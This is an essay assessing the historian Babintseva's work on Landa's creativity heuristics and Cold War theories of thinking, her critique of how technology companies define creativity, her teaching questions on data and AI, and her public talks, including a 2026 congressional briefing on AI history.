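In *Rules of Creative Thinking*, Babintseva argues that Landa's work does not fit the Cold War belief in reasoning by rules alone. She compares his heuristic instructions to what the historian Lorraine Daston calls "thick rules", which early modern practitioners of the arts used to refine their judgement without replacing it. For example, Landa advises students to try another method when one fails, but leaves them to choose which. The comparison does not work for his algorithms, which were meant to determine every step.

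Babintseva also argues that Landa's instructions kept people's thinking within limits that suited the Soviet state and, later, American companies. She bases this partly on his career after he left the Soviet Union. His son Boris, a dissident, married an American and emigrated in 1975, which endangered Landa's reputation as a loyal citizen. Landa followed a year later and settled in New York, where he developed training materials for clerks at banks and insurance companies. He offered productivity gains of 75 to 90 percent.

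That figure comes from a 1992 *Business Week* article, "Lev Landa's Worker Miracles". Babintseva presents it as part of Landa's sales pitch and gives no baseline or comparison group. Even real gains would not show that the clerks had become more creative, since clear step-by-step procedures can make office work much faster. His American business is therefore better evidence of what companies wanted from him than of how well his theory of creativity worked.

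Babintseva also notes that there is no historical record of anyone using the AHT to teach advanced science or engineering. She concludes that it never helped to train "new Marxes, Watsons and Einsteins". The missing records are weak evidence that the theory itself was limited. Landa wrote mainly for school students and later for office workers, so there would probably be few records of the AHT's use in advanced science however well it worked. A hint such as "examine the object from various vantage points" could also help a research scientist or a dissident.

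The exercises support her interpretation better. In each, someone else has already decided which problem is worth solving. A student can add a line to the diagram or abandon a method that is not working, but Landa's rules for geometry have no step for asking whether the theorem is worth proving.

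## What has she said in public about AI today?

Babintseva has written very little about present-day AI. Her longest comment in her own name comes at the end of her October 2020 essay, two years before ChatGPT's release. It is more about people who work at technology companies than about the systems they build. The essay, her interview with Harvey Mudd College that autumn and her university profiles contain no statement on AI safety, alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals people intend), regulation or catastrophic risk.

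### Creativity at technology companies

Babintseva discusses the present in the essay's last two paragraphs. She starts with four examples of creative thinking that challenged the accepted art or science of their time: Picasso's cubism, Shostakovich's Seventh Symphony, Einstein's theory of relativity, and Watson and Crick's model of DNA. She argues that the rule-bound creativity of the American and Soviet teaching projects could not have produced anything comparable, because it followed "existing dogmas" and solved specific problems for the two Cold War regimes.

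She writes that creativity is still highly prized in today's economy. High-tech companies have often claimed that their programmers and engineers are uniquely creative, and she writes that these claims "contributed to the devaluation of other forms of cognitive labor". She expects her book to make readers question how such companies define creativity and reconsider the mental and physical work that society treats as less creative.

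Babintseva doesn't say what connects the two halves of this argument. The link is presumably that institutions define creativity to suit their needs. If Cold War engineers and officials could do this, companies can too, and someone who knows the history will find it easier to question the companies' definition.

The analogy is reasonable, but the essay doesn't trace any influence from PLATO or Landa to a present-day technology company. The two ideas of creativity also seem quite different. Technology companies often praise their staff for breaking with established methods, which sounds more like Einstein than a PLATO lesson. Babintseva could reply that programmers mostly solve problems their managers have chosen, so the companies are describing rule-bound creativity in grander language. This would be a stronger argument than the one she makes, though she would need evidence about programmers'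 daily work.

Landa's American career is the part of her research that comes closest to connecting her historical work with her criticism of high-tech companies. In the essay she mentions only that he trained American managers. Her later work on his training materials for bank and insurance clerks is more relevant, because it shows companies using a theory of creative thinking to speed up routine office work. But these were banks and insurers, not the high-tech companies she criticizes, and speeding up clerical work doesn't show that anyone valued it less.

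The claim about devaluation has the least support. Babintseva's only source for the present day is Lilly Irani's 2015 article "The Cultural Work of Microwork". Microwork consists of small paid online tasks, such as labelling images, so the article is relevant to the workers Babintseva has in mind, but she cites it for the claim that companies describe their engineers as uniquely creative. Her next sentence, about how these descriptions affected other workers, has no citation.

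Companies may instead pay engineers well because their skills are scarce and profitable, and then call the work creative because it already has high status. To show that the language itself did harm, Babintseva would need evidence such as a company cutting the pay or standing of some jobs after it began calling others creative.

Her claim about the Cold War is also too strong. She writes that the developers' kind of creativity "could not produce any significant shift" in science, the arts or the humanities, but gives no evidence about what the students went on to do. Einstein is a very demanding standard, since hardly any teaching method could be expected to produce someone like him.

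The essay is also inconsistent about rules. Babintseva attributes to both countries a creativity that relied "uncritically on the knowledge of formal rules". But in the paragraph before, she explains that Landa thought deductive logic could not capture creative thinking, and that he never formalized his heuristic advice because he meant it only for people. *Rules of Creative Thinking*, published three years later, is more careful because it compares his heuristics to rules that leave room for judgement.

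These gaps are understandable in a short essay introducing an unfinished book to a college audience, but they would matter more in the book itself, if it still covers the subject. Her Purdue University profile now describes the book as a study of the theories of thinking and learning that led people to believe computers could augment human thought. The description doesn't mention technology companies or undervalued work.

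### What she asks students

Babintseva's teaching deals with the present more directly than her publications do. At Harvey Mudd College, which specializes in science and engineering, she taught "Data and Society" and "Human and Artificial Minds". She encouraged students to ask how computing, AI and data technologies affect people differently by race, gender and class. According to the college, she wanted the answers to help them become "responsible developers and consumers of digital technology".

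Harvey Mudd's 2020 profile includes three of her questions: who benefits from data collection today, whose data has been targeted most, and what the social and ethical consequences are of introducing AI into government. In the later Minnesota profile, the question about who benefits is about the past, the question about government refers to "numerical technologies" instead of AI, and a new question concerns the kind of intelligence that AI projects have imitated.

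The last change makes the question much broader. A government that ranks schools by their test scores is using a numerical technology even if it uses no AI. Students can therefore compare a new system with older ways of governing by numbers and ask which of its problems are new. In both versions, the question is about how governments use technology, not how they should regulate the companies that make it.

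Her own research is most useful for the question about intelligence. In her 2020 essay, she writes that practitioners of early AI in the United States saw human thinking as a process of deduction. Students can use Pushkin's criticism as an example of what a program built on that view might leave out.

The questions about data are harder to answer from her published work. The Logic Theory Machine and the PLATO lessons relied mainly on rules and material people wrote for them, not on large collections of personal data, so a course on who gains from data collection would need other cases. Asking whose data has been "targeted" is also somewhat leading, because the word implies that the collection was selective and perhaps harmful.

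In the Harvey Mudd interview, Babintseva recommended *Labyrinths*, a collection of stories by the Argentine writer Jorge Luis Borges. She admired it as a reflection on living in a world that was becoming "increasingly codified, calculated and calculating". She said that in the mid-twentieth century the general public thought computer programs would soon control everything. She compared the book to *Black Mirror*, the television series about the dark side of technology, "except for less doom and gloom".

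She was describing what people expected at the time, not making her own prediction. Some of the Soviet researchers she has studied found algorithms too rigid, and they were less confident than the public she describes.

Her Purdue profile lists no courses, but it states that she accepts graduate students interested in the twentieth-century history of computing, data and the mind sciences "in the West". The limit to the West is surprising because most of her published work is about the Soviet Union.

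### Talks for wider audiences

In November 2020 Babintseva gave a live interview with Slava Gerovitch, the historian of Soviet cybernetics, as part of a University of Pittsburgh series on the United States and Russia. The recording, SRB Podcast's *The Wired Cold War* (2020), came out on 4 December and lasts about 73 minutes.

The hosts introduced cybernetics as part of a technological race in which the United States and the Soviet Union each tried to prove that its political system was better. They said the United States won the contest to build a national information network because its military developed ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. They planned to ask what Soviet and American scientists wanted from cybernetics and what its role was in the Cold War. In her essay, published a few weeks earlier, Babintseva was more interested in how similar the two countries' ideas about the mind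 had become than in which country was ahead.

Her public lecture at Purdue on the Apollo programme was further from AI. nanoHUB, a website for nanotechnology research and education, summarizes the lecture's subject as "the role of transistors in the race to the moon". Transistors are the tiny electronic switches in computer circuits, so the lecture dealt with hardware, whereas most of her work is about theories of thinking.

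### The 2026 congressional briefing

Babintseva's most prominent public appearance on AI was a briefing for the US Congress on 27 February 2026. The American Historical Association held it in the Rayburn House Office Building in Washington. C-SPAN, a broadcaster that covers the US government, recorded the briefing and showed it on C-SPAN2 on 16 May. The association also has the recording on its website.

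Babintseva appeared with three other panelists. Sarah Igo of Vanderbilt University has written a history of privacy in modern America. Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University studies how computing experts changed American debates about missile defence, and is writing a book on cybersecurity. Aaron Mendon-Plasek, Babintseva's colleague at Purdue, is a historian of machine learning. The moderator was Kathryn Cramer Brownell, a historian of media and politics who directs the Purdue centre that co-sponsored the briefing.

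Purdue University's *Congressional Briefing on the History of AI, Privacy and Security* summarizes the panel's discussion as a whole. The panel discussed how Americans' ideas about privacy and national security had changed with new technologies, from cameras and telephones to chatbots and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio made with AI). It also used the laws and policies that followed earlier inventions to consider the strengths and limits of current American privacy rules.

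The panelists also discussed how political decisions had helped create the conditions for modern AI. The federal government had limited its oversight of privacy and prioritized commercializing the internet, which made available much of the data that machine learning now uses. The panelists challenged simple accounts of AI's development, pointing to the variety of research communities involved and the influence of national security.

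Purdue does not attribute any of these points to a particular speaker. A photograph shows Babintseva presenting from the podium, so she did more than answer questions, but the summary reveals little about what she contributed. All of the summary's main themes already appear in a handout that the American Historical Association (2025) produced for an earlier event without her.

The association had planned the briefing for 29 October 2025 but postponed it because of a government shutdown. Igo, Mendon-Plasek and Slayton instead took part in an American Historical Association webinar that day, moderated by Brownell. The handout accompanied the webinar, so its more specific arguments should not be credited to Babintseva. One of those arguments is that technologists have used an oversimplified history to present certain forms of AI as inevitable.

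Babintseva's research would fit the panel's theme of varied research communities, since she argues that the history of AI should include psychologists and the builders of teaching computers. The format gave her little room to recommend legislation, because the association intends these briefings to give historical background to congressional staff, journalists and others who work on policy, and it avoids promoting particular policies or bills.
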